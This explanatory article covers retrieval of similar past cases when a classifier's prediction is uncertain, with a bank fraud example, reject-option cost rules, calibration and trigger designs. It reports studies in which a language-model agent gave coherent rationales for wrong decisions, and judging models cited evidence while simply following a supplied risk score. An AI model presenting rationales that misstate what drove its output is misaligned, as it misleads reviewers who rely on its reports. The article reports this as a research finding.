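# Retrieving similar past cases when a machine learning prediction is uncertain

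## What does it mean to fall back on similar past cases?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as labeling a payment "fraudulent" or "legitimate". Most classifiers also give a confidence score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the category is correct. A retrieval fallback is an extra step for inputs on which that score is inconclusive. The system looks up similar past cases and their outcomes, then uses them to decide the category, passes them to a second model, or shows them to a human reviewer. Much of the available evidence comes from systems that retrieve similar cases for every input, so applying it to fallbacks requires some care.

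### From a score to a decision

Suppose a bank's classifier gives a transfer a fraud score of 0.55. The bank releases transfers that score below 0.20 and blocks those above 0.80, so this one needs a fallback. The rule that sends a transfer to the fallback is called the trigger, and here it is a score between 0.20 and 0.80. How wide that range should be depends partly on the classifier's calibration, meaning whether about 55 per cent of transfers that score 0.55 turn out to be fraudulent. The share of transfers that the classifier decides without the fallback is its coverage.

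The system now searches the case base, its store of past transfers. Each transfer is recorded as "fraud" or "legitimate", but the record may be wrong or out of date. For example, if an account holder never noticed a theft, the bank still has that transfer on file as legitimate.

A search for similar cases needs a measure of similarity. The system therefore represents each transfer by an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that the distance between two lists can stand for the dissimilarity of two cases. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but two will do here. If the new transfer has the embedding (0.40, 0.70) and past transfer A has (0.46, 0.78), the straight-line distance between them is √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10. Nearest-neighbour search finds the *k* past cases at the smallest distance, the neighbours. With *k* = 5 the bank gets these:

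| Past transfer | Embedding | Distance *d* | Recorded outcome | Weight 1/*d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.46, 0.78) | 0.10 | fraud | 10 |
| B | (0.40, 0.90) | 0.20 | legitimate | 5 |
| C | (0.52, 0.86) | 0.20 | legitimate | 5 |
| D | (0.55, 0.90) | 0.25 | fraud | 4 |
| E | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.50 | legitimate | 2 |

In a plain vote "legitimate" wins by three to two, and the fraud share is 2/5 = 0.40. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, used this share as a rough estimate of how confident a fraud analyst would be after looking at the neighbours. They also gave a second formula, in which a neighbour counts for more the closer it lies:

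fraud share = (sum of 1/*d* over the fraudulent neighbours) / (sum of 1/*d* over all neighbours)

For the transfer, this gives a weighted fraud share of 14/26, or about 0.54, so the majority flips to fraud. With *k* = 1 the answer would also be fraud, since A is the closest case. If A's recorded outcome were wrong, correcting it would lower the weighted share to 4/26, or about 0.15. The vote depends heavily on the weighting, the choice of *k* and the accuracy of individual records, and its result shows none of these.

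This bank leaves the decision to an analyst. She looks at the five transfers, notices that A went to the same account as the new one, and calls the account holder, who denies ordering the payment. She blocks the new transfer. The bank adds it to the case base with the outcome "fraud", so it can be retrieved as a neighbour of a later transfer.

### The case-based reasoning cycle

The idea comes from case-based reasoning, a field of artificial intelligence. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) traces the field to Roger Schank's theory of how people are reminded of earlier situations. The first case-based reasoning system was CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner built at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. In one of Aamodt and Plaza's examples, a physician is reminded of a patient from two weeks ago with the same important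 symptoms, and reuses that patient's diagnosis and treatment. In another, a financial consultant remembers a company in similar trouble and recommends that the bank refuse the loan.

They describe the process as a cycle of four steps:

1. Retrieve the most similar case or cases.
2. Reuse the information in them to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposal after testing it.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with future problems.

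In simple classification, the program reuses an old case by copying its class to the new one, ignoring the differences between them. Aamodt and Plaza call this a trivial type of reuse. The systems they regard as typical adapt the old solution to the new circumstances, and their cases contain much more than feature values and a class. By that standard, the bank's five transfers belong to what they call instance-based reasoning, which uses a large number of examples to compensate for the lack of detail in each one.

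The third step is easy to skip in a fallback. Aamodt and Plaza note that the result of a medical treatment may take anything from hours to months to appear, and that until then the case must be marked in the case base as not yet evaluated. If the analyst had released the transfer and the bank had immediately stored it as legitimate, the next vote would have counted her opinion as fact. Weerts and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard, which is to show unverified cases in a different colour on the analyst's screen, because in fields such as money laundering nobody knows the true class of every past case.

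A system can also try past cases first and fall back on a model. CASEY, an early program for diagnosing heart disease, used a slow causal model of the heart only when past cases failed to give a correct solution.

### Fallback and constant retrieval

*Cascading Classifiers* (Alpaydin and Kaynak, 1998) describes an early retrieval fallback for reading handwritten digits. A simple linear model assigns a probability to each of the ten possible digits. If the highest probability exceeds a threshold, the system outputs that digit. Otherwise, it uses the three nearest stored examples to decide. Unusually, the case base holds only exceptions, which are digits from a separate validation set that the linear model misread or read with too little confidence. At a threshold of 0.99, 7 per cent of the examples were exceptions, and the system used the neighbours for 18 per cent of the test digits, so coverage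 was 82 per cent. Because few digits needed a search and each search ran through a small store, the system made only about 1.3 per cent of the distance calculations that a full nearest-neighbour method would have needed.

Alpaydin and Kaynak also tried a threshold of 1.00. No digit can pass it, so the system stores every example and consults neighbours for every input. They describe the cascade at this setting as a plain vote between the linear model and the neighbours. Fallback and constant retrieval therefore differ in degree, and the trigger setting determines how often a system retrieves past cases.

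Tang and Zhao (2026), in *T-DuMpRa*, classify skin images and compare each one with stored prototypes, which are the centres of clusters of training images. The comparison affects the output only when the classifier's top probability is low and the similarity evidence points clearly to a different class. It therefore acts as a fallback, although the search runs every time. Tang and Zhao describe the result as evidence that clinicians can check. However, a prototype is an average, so there is no single patient whose later history a clinician could look up.

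In the research, retrieving similar cases for every input is more common than retrieving them only for uncertain ones. Weerts and colleagues show similar cases for every fraud alert, and several of the systems described below retrieve for every post or question. An average over all inputs includes many easy ones, where nearly all the neighbours have the same outcome and the classifier would have been right anyway. Uncertain inputs tend to lie where the categories overlap, so their neighbours are more likely to have different outcomes, as the five transfers do. Reviewers may also respond differently when cases appear only as a fallback, because their appearance is a sign that the prediction was uncertain.

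### Three uses of the retrieved cases

The most direct way to use similar past cases is to let them decide the label. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for content moderation at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. One model turns each new post into a structured summary that keeps suspicious phrases verbatim, and another turns the summary into an embedding. The system then retrieves the 16 nearest of 40,000 stored posts. Each stored post has its own similarity threshold, which is higher if the post's hostility is only implicit, and it casts one vote for its current label if the new post is similar enough. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. The system retrieves cases for every new post and falls back on human review when none of the 16 reaches its threshold. When the platform changes its policy, staff relabel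 stored posts without changing the models. Lu and colleagues call the stored posts precedents, a word that in law implies a reason for deciding the same way, but these precedents affect the decision only through their similarity and number.

Retrieved cases can also be given to a second model, usually a language model, as input for its answer. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) applies this approach to fraud detection with a method called *FinFRE-RAG*. In one example, an open language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated how suspicious a fraudulent payment of about $12 was. Without similar cases, it gave a score of 2, and its explanation described the small amount and ordinary email provider as reassuring. With labelled examples, it gave a 4, and its explanation cited five similar payments that had been fraudulent. The cases moved the score in the right direction, but a single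 example shows only that this can happen.

Broader tests have given mixed results. In *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse*, Yin and Leake (2026) had six language models answer exam questions in history, science and mathematics. Before each new question, the model read the most similar earlier question, its own answer to it, and whether that answer had been correct. The new exchange then joined the case base, as in the fourth step of Aamodt and Plaza's cycle. With these cases, phi-4 rose from 78.8 to 90.9 per cent correct in mathematics, while gpt-3.5-turbo fell from 66.9 to 64.3 per cent in science. Results differed statistically significantly from those of the same model without cases in four of the 18 combinations of model and subject.

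The published system closest to the bank's transfer also gives a language model this role. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, trained a classifier on simulated mobile-money transactions and passed those with intermediate scores to a language-model agent. The agent could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the main reasons for it, the surrounding accounts, and the distances to reference cases with known labels. It then returned a decision with a written rationale. On a balanced sample of cases, the agent was right 65.0 per cent of the time, against 71.7 per cent for the classifier alone. When the two disagreed, the agent had usually replaced a correct decision with an error, and it gave a coherent rationale for each of these errors. The result shows that a step meant to improve decisions on uncertain cases can make them worse. It doesn't establish whether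 retrieval itself helps or harms, because the data are synthetic and the agent had other evidence besides the cases.

A rationale may also cite evidence that had no influence on the output. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) audited a language-model pipeline for monitoring cryptocurrency for this problem. It gave the judging model the same evidence twice, once with a risk score of 0.10 and once with 0.90. On 24 real transactions, under the pipeline's own prompt, all four models tested followed the score on every pair. The evidence was transaction facts and regulatory clauses, so the experiment did not directly test the use of past cases. But a model that reads retrieved cases alongside a classifier's score could fail in the same way, and its list of cited cases would look as orderly as if those cases had influenced the output.

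Finally, the system can show the cases to a person, who then makes the decision. Weerts and colleagues designed such a screen for analysts at the Dutch bank Rabobank. It shows the model's confidence next to a plot of the alert and its neighbours, in which distance represents dissimilarity and colour represents the true class. This is a recommendation-plus-cases display. A cases-only display leaves out the recommendation, so the reviewer has to form a view from the cases. Aamodt and Plaza describe help-desk systems from the early 1990s that worked similarly, retrieving old cases for the user to read without producing a conclusion.

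### Auditable and persuasive

Designers often present retrieved cases as a way to let people inspect an output. Sharma defines auditability as the ability to reconstruct which model outputs, evidence and decision rules contributed to an outcome, and expressly excludes the quality of the explanation. A reviewer who must accept or reject an output needs a stricter standard, under which an output is auditable if checking its basis lets the reviewer tell right outputs from wrong ones. The analyst did this by discovering the shared receiving account. A display is persuasive if it makes reviewers more likely to accept an output, whether or not the output is right. The central question about retrieval fallbacks is whether the cases help a reviewer judge an output or just make the reviewer more likely to accept it.

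*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments in which 349 people rated the correctness of a neural network's readings of handwritten digits on a five-point scale. Some saw the three training images nearest to each digit, and the others saw three unrelated images. People who saw the nearest images rated wrong readings as slightly more correct, averaging 1.82 against 1.62 in the first experiment and 1.40 against 1.24 in the second. Ratings of right readings hardly changed, but in the first experiment they were already near 4.7 and had little room to rise. The effect on wrong readings is small, and nearly everyone still recognised them as wrong, as one would expect with digits. Some participants may have been more forgiving because they could see how the mistake arose. Even so, the examples moved judgements in the wrong direction. Examples also appeared with every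 digit, so the results are not specific to readings the network was uncertain about.

The reason is probably how the examples were found. Ford and colleagues searched with the network's own feature weights, so when the network misclassified a 6 as a 0, the search returned zeros that looked like sixes. These neighbours appeared to confirm the error. Neighbours can also contradict a wrong output, for instance when a classifier recommends releasing a transfer but four of the five nearest past transfers were fraudulent.

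One display can therefore have both effects. Suppose a classifier makes 100 wrong recommendations, and the neighbours contradict 60 of them and agree with the other 40. Without any cases, reviewers accept half of each group, or 30 and 20. With the cases on the screen, reviewers accept 12 of the 60 and 32 of the 40. Over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong recommendations, falls from 50 to 44 overall, but it rises from 20 to 32 where the neighbours agree with the classifier. If an experiment reported only the total, the display would look like a modest success.

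## When should a system stop relying on its own prediction?

The bank in the earlier example uses the fallback for fraud scores between 0.20 and 0.80. Limits like these depend on the cost of an error, the cost of a review and how often the reviewer is wrong. They work as intended only if the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities. Even then, an input unlike anything in the training data can score outside the range and not trigger the fallback.

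### The cost of an error and the cost of a review

Suppose a wrong decision costs the bank 10 units and a review by an analyst who never makes mistakes costs 1. If the classifier has a chance *p* of being wrong about a transfer, acting on its output costs 10*p* on average. The review is cheaper when 10*p* is greater than 1, so the bank should refer any transfer for which *p* is above 0.1.

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces his work on the problem to 1957. Researchers call a system's ability to withhold a decision a reject option. With two categories, the system withholds its decision when the predicted probability falls within a band in the middle of the scale. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the band as *c* to 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an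 error. The bank's limits of 0.20 and 0.80 correspond to *c* = 0.2, which implies that an error costs five times as much as a review. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, the band would widen to run from 0.10 to 0.90.

The band doesn't have to be symmetrical. Suppose releasing a fraudulent transfer costs 10, blocking a legitimate one costs 2, and a review still costs 1. For a transfer with a fraud probability of *q*, releasing it costs 10*q* on average and blocking it costs 2(1 − *q*). Review is the cheapest option only when *q* is between 0.1 and 0.5, so a bank with these costs would block a transfer with a fraud probability of 0.6 without reviewing it.

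Analysts also make mistakes. If the analyst is wrong 20 per cent of the time, a review costs 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 on average, and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.3. In general:

refer when *p* > (cost of a review / cost of an error) + *e*

Here *e* is the reviewer's chance of being wrong about that input. With two categories and accurate probabilities, *p* never exceeds 0.5, so at these costs an analyst who is wrong 40 per cent of the time is not worth consulting. Referred transfers tend to be harder to judge than average, so a bank that measures *e* on a random sample will probably underestimate it.

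The same test applies to an automated fallback. Sharma's language-model agent made more errors than the classifier alone, so using it would not have been worthwhile even if it had been free. For a human reviewer, similar cases are worth showing if they lower *e* by enough to justify the extra reading time.

### Why a score of 0.7 may not mean 70 per cent

Chow's rule is based on the actual chance of error, but a classifier outputs only a score. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) warn in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* that raw confidence values are often poorly calibrated. The table below gives invented results for a classifier that sorts 1,000 documents into several categories.

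| Top score | Documents | Average score | Right | Coverage if the threshold is at the bottom of this band | Errors among documents decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 90% | 50% | 10.0% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 75% | 70% | 14.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 50% | 85% | 20.6% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 45% | 95% | 24.2% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 0.55 | 40% | 100% | 26.0% |

The expected calibration error is a common measure of miscalibration. It takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each band, then averages those gaps, weighting each band by its size. Here it is 11 percentage points.

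The last two columns trace a risk-coverage curve, where risk means the share of errors among the inputs that the classifier decides without the fallback. Lowering the threshold increases coverage but usually also increases risk. Chow's rule picks a point on this curve. With a reviewer who is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the limit on the chance of error is 0.3. The right threshold for this classifier is 0.8, rather than the 0.7 that this limit suggests, because the classifier is wrong on half of the 150 documents scoring between 0.7 and 0.8. Deciding those documents automatically costs 750 units in errors, while reviewing them would cost 450.

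At a threshold of 0.7, only 20.6 per cent of all the documents decided are wrong. This is well under the limit, but it hides the mistake because the easy documents offset the band with a high error rate. When setting a threshold, it is better to check the error rate just above it than the average over everything that passes.

A developer can correct the scores using labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on, for instance by replacing 0.75 with the observed 0.50. Methods such as isotonic regression do this without reversing the order of any two scores, so they cannot move a right output above a wrong one that scored higher. A classifier that gave every document in the table a score of 0.74 would be perfectly calibrated, since 740 of the 1,000 are right, but no threshold could separate its right outputs from its wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues point out that even after calibration,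 a higher score does not always mean a higher chance of being right.

### Calibration when retrieval follows

Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, tested how calibration affects a retrieval trigger. Three language models answered questions that require several facts, 1,852 from HotpotQA and 605 from the harder MuSiQue. Each model answered every question with no retrieved text and then after one, two and three batches of passages, stating its confidence each time. Chhikara stored these answers and replayed them under a single rule. The system answered as soon as confidence reached 0.7, and otherwise retrieved the next batch. If confidence was still below 0.7 after three batches, it withheld the answer. Chhikara applied the rule once with the stated confidence and once with calibrated confidence, so any difference in the results came from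 the confidence scores.

Calibration raised accuracy among the answers given by 15.8 to 41.0 percentage points for all three models on both collections, but it reduced coverage. The most extreme case was Mistral Small 4 on MuSiQue, where accuracy among the answers given rose from 15.9 to 45.5 per cent while coverage fell from 99.7 to 7.3 per cent. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 84 to about 4, and right answers from about 16 to about 3. Whether this is an improvement depends on the fallback. Chhikara gave no credit for withheld answers, but a competent human reviewer would have answered some of those questions correctly.

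The 45.5 per cent is also well below the 70 per cent that the threshold was meant to guarantee. Chhikara fitted the calibration on both collections together, using only answers given before any retrieval. The calibration reduced the error at first, but after three batches of passages the calibrated scores were less accurate than the raw ones for all three models. For Mistral, the calibration error was 23.0 percentage points with the calibrated scores and 15.4 with the raw ones. Developers whose system passes retrieved cases to a second model should therefore check that model's calibration when the cases are included in its input.

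A second problem with using confidence to trigger retrieval is that a low score indicates that the current answer may be wrong, but the benefit of retrieval depends on whether the next answer will be better. On average, another batch of passages turned a wrong answer into a right one 17.7 per cent of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 3.6 per cent of the time. These averages do not show that confidence can identify the questions on which retrieval will help. In the cost rule, the system has some information about *p* but none about *e*.

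This experiment probably makes retrieval look more useful than it would be in classification. Chhikara built each series of passages to include the supporting facts. A passage can also contain the answer to a question, while a past case records only how a different case turned out.

### Triggers that use the classifier's scores

The simplest trigger refers an input when the top score is too low. A second looks at the gap between the top two scores. A third uses entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the categories:

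entropy = −(sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over all categories)

With three or more categories, these triggers can disagree. Suppose one document gets the scores 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, and another gets 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Both have the same top score, but the gap between the top two scores is 0.02 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the first is more uncertain by that measure. The entropies are about 1.12 and 1.50 bits, so the second is more uncertain by entropy. If the fallback is meant to settle a choice between two candidates, the gap is the more natural measure.

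With only two categories, the top score, the gap between the two scores and the entropy all depend on a single probability, so they rank inputs identically by uncertainty. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) trained a classifier to sort 6,932 records from eight reviews of drug research into relevant and irrelevant, and scored every record in three separate runs. A gap below 0.15 flagged 14.5 per cent of the records as uncertain, including 21.1 per cent of the relevant ones. An entropy test set at 90 per cent of the maximum flagged 42.2 per cent, including 53.1 per cent of the relevant ones. The entropy test also flagged every record that the gap test did, because the gap test flags records with a top score below 0.575 and the entropy test flags those below about 0.68. The difference in how many records they flagged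 comes from the thresholds, so it does not favour either measure.

Another limitation is that their measure of success, the share of relevant papers flagged, differs from the share of errors caught, because a relevant paper that the classifier confidently and correctly includes does not need a flag.

Rahgozar and Mortezaagha included a third test, which compared a paper's text embedding with an embedding learned from related papers. The test was never triggered because its cosine similarity threshold was 0 and the lowest similarity in the data was 0.05. Thresholds should be checked against the range of values in the data.

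In another part of the study, a language model screened each record, and a hedged or less confident answer triggered a second attempt with the classifier's scores added. This happened for 22.2 per cent of records, and the model never changed its decision. The study concludes that language models cannot usefully select their own cases for a second look. Second calls on a fifth of the records should have raised token use noticeably, but the reported average is 323 tokens per record, against 324 for a single call. The pipeline may not have made or counted the second calls as described, so the finding that no decisions changed needs replication.

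A better test of a trigger is whether the model is wrong more often on the inputs that activate it than on inputs in general. *ExDR* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first of these two error rates for fake-news detection, where a model classifies a post as real or fake and can retrieve labelled posts when it is unsure. The trigger starts retrieval only if three signals are all weak: the model's preference for one label over the other, the number of likely alternative words that support the label, and the average probability of the words in the model's explanation.

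The same signals can identify errors much better in one model than in another. Before training on the task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B misclassified 38.8 per cent of the posts that fired the trigger, compared with 36.5 per cent of all posts. The two rates differed by less than five percentage points in four of the five models, so the trigger did little better than random selection. After training, the same five models misclassified 14 to 16 per cent of all posts but 50 to 67 per cent of those that fired the trigger.

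Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels. The system takes labelled cases that were not used in training and, for each one, computes 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. With 99 such cases and a target of 90 per cent, it uses the 90th smallest value as its limit. If the limit is 0.60, the set for a new input contains every label with a probability of at least 0.40. The bank's transfer, at 0.55 for fraud and 0.45 for legitimate, gets both labels and goes to the fallback. A transfer at 0.85 for fraud gets only "fraud", so the system can decide it. *Classification with Reject Option* connects this method with partial rejection, in which a system rules out some labels without choosing between the rest.

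If new inputs come from the same source as the 99 cases, the set will contain the true label at least 90 per cent of the time on average. That average covers all inputs, and the error rate can exceed 10 per cent among those the system decides on its own. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 transfers get both labels and 500 get one. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so if the sets miss the true label for 100 transfers, all 100 are among the 500 that the system decides on its own, and its error rate on those is 20 per cent.

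### Triggers that use distance

A trigger can also be based on the input's distance from the training cases instead of the classifier's scores. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) accept a prediction only if at least *N* training images lie within a distance *L* of the new image. They applied the rule to six image classifiers, measuring distances between embeddings produced by separate models. They tuned *N* and *L* on part of ImageNet-V2, a test set that resembles the training images, then tested the rule on the rest of ImageNet-V2 and on ObjectNet, whose photographs are much less similar to the training images.

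The gain measures how much accuracy rose as coverage fell, where 0 means no improvement over accepting every prediction and 1 means perfect accuracy at every level of coverage from 10 per cent upwards. For the classifier DeiT-Base, the gain was 0.449 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.214 on ObjectNet, where it varied widely between subsets. The gain depended heavily on the embedding model, and with the weakest of the six it was only 0.194 on ImageNet-V2. Because these figures compare against accepting every prediction, they don't show whether distance works better than the classifier's own top score.

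This rule takes no account of the neighbours' labels. Jiang and colleagues bring them in with the trust score:

trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

The bank's classifier predicts fraud with a confidence of 0.55. The nearest fraudulent transfer is A, at a distance of 0.10, and the nearest legitimate ones are B and C, at 0.20. The trust score is 0.20 / 0.10 = 2, so the neighbours support the prediction. A score below 1 would be a warning, because the nearest case would belong to another class.

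Before calculating distances, Jiang and colleagues remove a chosen fraction of the training cases in each class, those with the fewest close neighbours in their own class, which may be outliers. This filter protects the score from bad records, but it can also remove a rare and important case. In the bank's story, A was the one case that led the analyst to the truth. If A were an unusual fraud and the filter removed it, the nearest remaining fraudulent transfer would be D, at 0.25. The trust score would fall to 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8, and a prediction that had looked well supported would look doubtful.

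Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score identified correct predictions better than the classifier's own confidence when each case had a small or moderate number of features. With many features, the results were less clear and depended on which embedding was used to measure distance. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a classifier with a high trust score probably makes the same prediction as the best possible classifier for the available features. Where classes overlap, even the best possible classifier is often wrong, so a high trust score does not guarantee a correct prediction.

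A system can also combine scores and distances. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) describes a method that uses the classifier's scores for all classes and the input's similarity to its nearest neighbours in each class to estimate whether the prediction is trustworthy.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A prediction can be unreliable because the input is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. An ambiguous input lies in a region where the model cannot separate the known classes. An unfamiliar input is far from all the training cases, for example because of a broken sensor, a new type of fraud or a deliberate attempt to mislead the classifier. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls declining to predict ambiguity rejection in the first case and novelty rejection in the second.

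How much retrieval helps with ambiguity depends on the cause. Sometimes the model is too simple, as when it fits a straight line to a curved boundary. The neighbours may then share the right label even where the model is unsure, which is why Alpaydin and Kaynak could support a linear digit reader with stored examples. In other cases, the recorded features contain too little information to separate the classes. The neighbours then have mixed labels, and their vote mostly repeats the model's uncertainty. The bank's weighted vote of 0.54 added almost nothing to the classifier's 0.55. The receiving account in one of the records helped the analyst, as did the phone call it prompted.

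The neighbours of an unfamiliar input can be misleading. Suppose another transfer has five neighbours with the same outcomes as before, but each is 20 times as far away. The plain vote is still two to three, and the weighted fraud share is still 14/26 because multiplying every distance by the same number keeps the weights in the same proportion. Classifiers can be very confident about inputs far from their training data, so suppose also that the classifier gives this transfer a fraud score of 0.97. The table compares the triggers for the two transfers, using limits chosen for illustration.

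| Trigger | Original transfer | Unfamiliar transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Top score below 0.80 | 0.55: refer | 0.97: decide |
| Gap below 0.60 | 0.10: refer | 0.94: decide |
| Entropy above 0.72 | 0.99: refer | 0.19: decide |
| More than one label in the conformal set | both labels: refer | "fraud" only: decide |
| Trust score below 1 | 2: decide | 2: decide |
| Nearest past case farther than 0.50 | 0.10: decide | 2.00: refer |

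Only the distance test catches the unfamiliar transfer, and it misses the ambiguous one. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a trigger separate from the classifier can be added to any model and can stop an input before the classifier runs, but it usually detects only novelty. Detecting ambiguity requires information from the classifier, so how well the trigger works depends on the quality of the confidence score. A fallback that needs to handle both situations should test for both and treat them differently. An ambiguous transfer can go to the analyst with its neighbours, but an unfamiliar one should go without them or with a clear warning that no close match exists.

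Ding and colleagues' results fit this account. For every item, they retrieved labelled posts with similar text from a case base built on one news collection. On new posts from that collection, this lowered accuracy in four of the five models before task-specific training, by 1.7 to 8.8 percentage points. On posts from a different collection, using the same case base, accuracy fell in the same four models by 7.0 to 17.7 points. The drop was plausibly larger because these posts were less similar to the case base, although the two collections also differ in other ways. Poor matching is also part of the explanation, since retrieving by images and text together raised accuracy on the second collection in four of the five models.

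A confidence score for the match may not solve the problem. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) studied systems that store corrected facts alongside a language model and retrieve one when a question seems to call for it. "Retrieval always returns *something*," Singh notes, so a second component has to judge whether the retrieved fact applies. On one set of questions, Singh raised that component's threshold from 0.85 to 0.97, but no decisions changed because the wrong matches already had scores above 0.97.

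The best match's lead over the other candidates was more informative than its score. If the best match scores 0.99 and four unrelated facts score 0.98, the high score means very little. Singh trained a small model on such features. It separated reliable from unreliable retrievals well on questions from a collection it had not seen. Using it raised accuracy by 15.9 percentage points in two tests of 63 questions each.

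Singh then found that a one-line rule to always use the stored facts did just as well. Every question in the tests had a matching correction in the store, so declining to use the store was never the only right choice. When Singh deleted the matching correction for about half of the 1,689 questions, declining became the only right choice for 52 of them.

The task differs from classification because a stored fact either answers a question or does not, while a past case can be partly relevant. But evaluations of a retrieval fallback can have the same flaw as these tests. If every test input has a close and relevant past case, the evaluation cannot show whether the system would detect when there is none.

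## Which past cases should it retrieve and show?

Whether the case base contains a close match depends on how the system measures distance. Two transfers can have the same amount and time of day but go to very different accounts, and a search that ignores the receiving account will treat them as nearly identical. The designer also has to decide whether to search the whole case base or only the cases with a particular outcome. The distance measure and the scope of the search both affect whether the retrieved cases can reveal an error.

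### Similarity depends on the purpose

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) cites two classic objections to a single correct measure of similarity. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that similarity has no single definition, because people can compare things in many ways. The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed out that similarity judgements change with context and can be asymmetric, so someone may find A more like B than B is like A. A distance cannot reproduce this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

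Born and colleagues give an example with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. An image embedding that ignores context groups the canoe with the cart because both are vehicles. People asked to pick the pictures most similar to a deer chose the dog and the cart. Born and colleagues trained a model to adjust its similarity scores to the context picture, here the deer. It predicted people's choices up to 15 per cent more accurately than a version without the adjustment.

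When a system falls back on retrieval, which past cases count as similar depends on the decision being made. Two customers may pose similar credit risks but differ in how likely they are to be victims of fraud, so a bank should not assume that one embedding will serve both purposes. The same problem arises within a single medical record. In *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes* (2026), annotators compared ten patients with five others each and rated every pair separately in ten categories, giving 500 scores per annotator. A single distance would combine all ten categories, so a physician could not tell which ones made two patients similar.

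### Distance on features, contributions and embeddings

The simplest approach is to compare the recorded features directly. A weighted Euclidean distance lets some features count for more than others:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = √( sum of *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)² over all features *j* )

*x*ⱼ and *y*ⱼ are the two cases' values for feature *j*, and *w*ⱼ is its weight. With every weight set to 1, this is the straight-line distance used earlier. The features need a common scale first, or a difference of 100 euros in the amount would outweigh a difference of seven days in the age of the receiving account. According to Born and colleagues, Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that a geometric distance can match human judgements very well if the weights suit the context.

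A system can also compare what the features did to the model's score. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides a score among the features. It starts from the model's average score, reveals the features of the case one by one, and records how much the expected score changes each time. Since the change can depend on which features are already known, SHAP averages it over every possible order. The resulting SHAP values add up exactly:

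score = average score + sum of the SHAP values

Two transfers are close by this measure if the same features raised or lowered their scores by similar amounts.

The table compares a new transfer with two past ones, F and G, on two features that each range from 0 to 1. "Newness" is high when the receiving account opened recently. The model's average score is 0.10.

| | New transfer | F (legitimate) | G (fraud) |
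|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Newness of receiving account | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| SHAP value of amount | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| SHAP value of newness | +0.40 | +0.05 | +0.38 |
| Model's score | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Distance with equal weights | | **0.32** | 0.40 |
| Distance with a weight of 4 on newness | | 0.61 | **0.40** |
| Distance between SHAP values | | 0.35 | **0.10** |

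With equal weights, the nearest case is F, which was legitimate. Giving newness a weight of 4, or comparing SHAP values, makes the fraudulent transfer G the nearest. An analyst who sees only the nearest case would therefore get opposite impressions from the same case base, depending on a setting she probably never sees.

Searching by SHAP distance is useful for alerts because it groups those the model raised for similar reasons. If the model raised some past alerts mainly because the receiving account was new, and these were usually false alarms, the search will bring them together and show the pattern. But SHAP values cover only the features the model uses. In the earlier story, the analyst discovered the fraud because two transfers went to the same account. If the model had no feature for the account's identity, a search by SHAP distance could not retrieve a past case because it involved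 the same account.

Images and free text have no short list of features to weight, so systems usually compare embeddings. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) credits Caruana and colleagues (1999) with suggesting that a model report which examples it treats as most similar to the new one. In a neural network, this usually means comparing the values in a hidden layer, one of the intermediate stages between input and output.

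Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested 14 similarity measures in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. The measures compared raw inputs, hidden layers or gradients, which describe how further training on a case would change the model. One test checked whether a measure found different neighbours for a trained model than for a randomly initialised one. Distance between raw inputs failed because it doesn't depend on the model. Measures based on the last hidden layer passed when they used Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers.

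Hanawa and colleagues wanted explanations that reflect how the model reached its output, and a measure that ignores the model is useless for that. A reviewer looking for errors may instead need a measure that doesn't depend on the model, because neighbours from the model's own embedding tend to share its mistakes, as with the zeros that looked like sixes in Ford and colleagues' experiments. Neighbours from a separate embedding do not explain the output, but they are more likely to contradict it when it is wrong. A system that uses a separate embedding should make this clear to the reviewer, who might otherwise mistake the cases for the model's reasons.

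### An early system for fraud alerts

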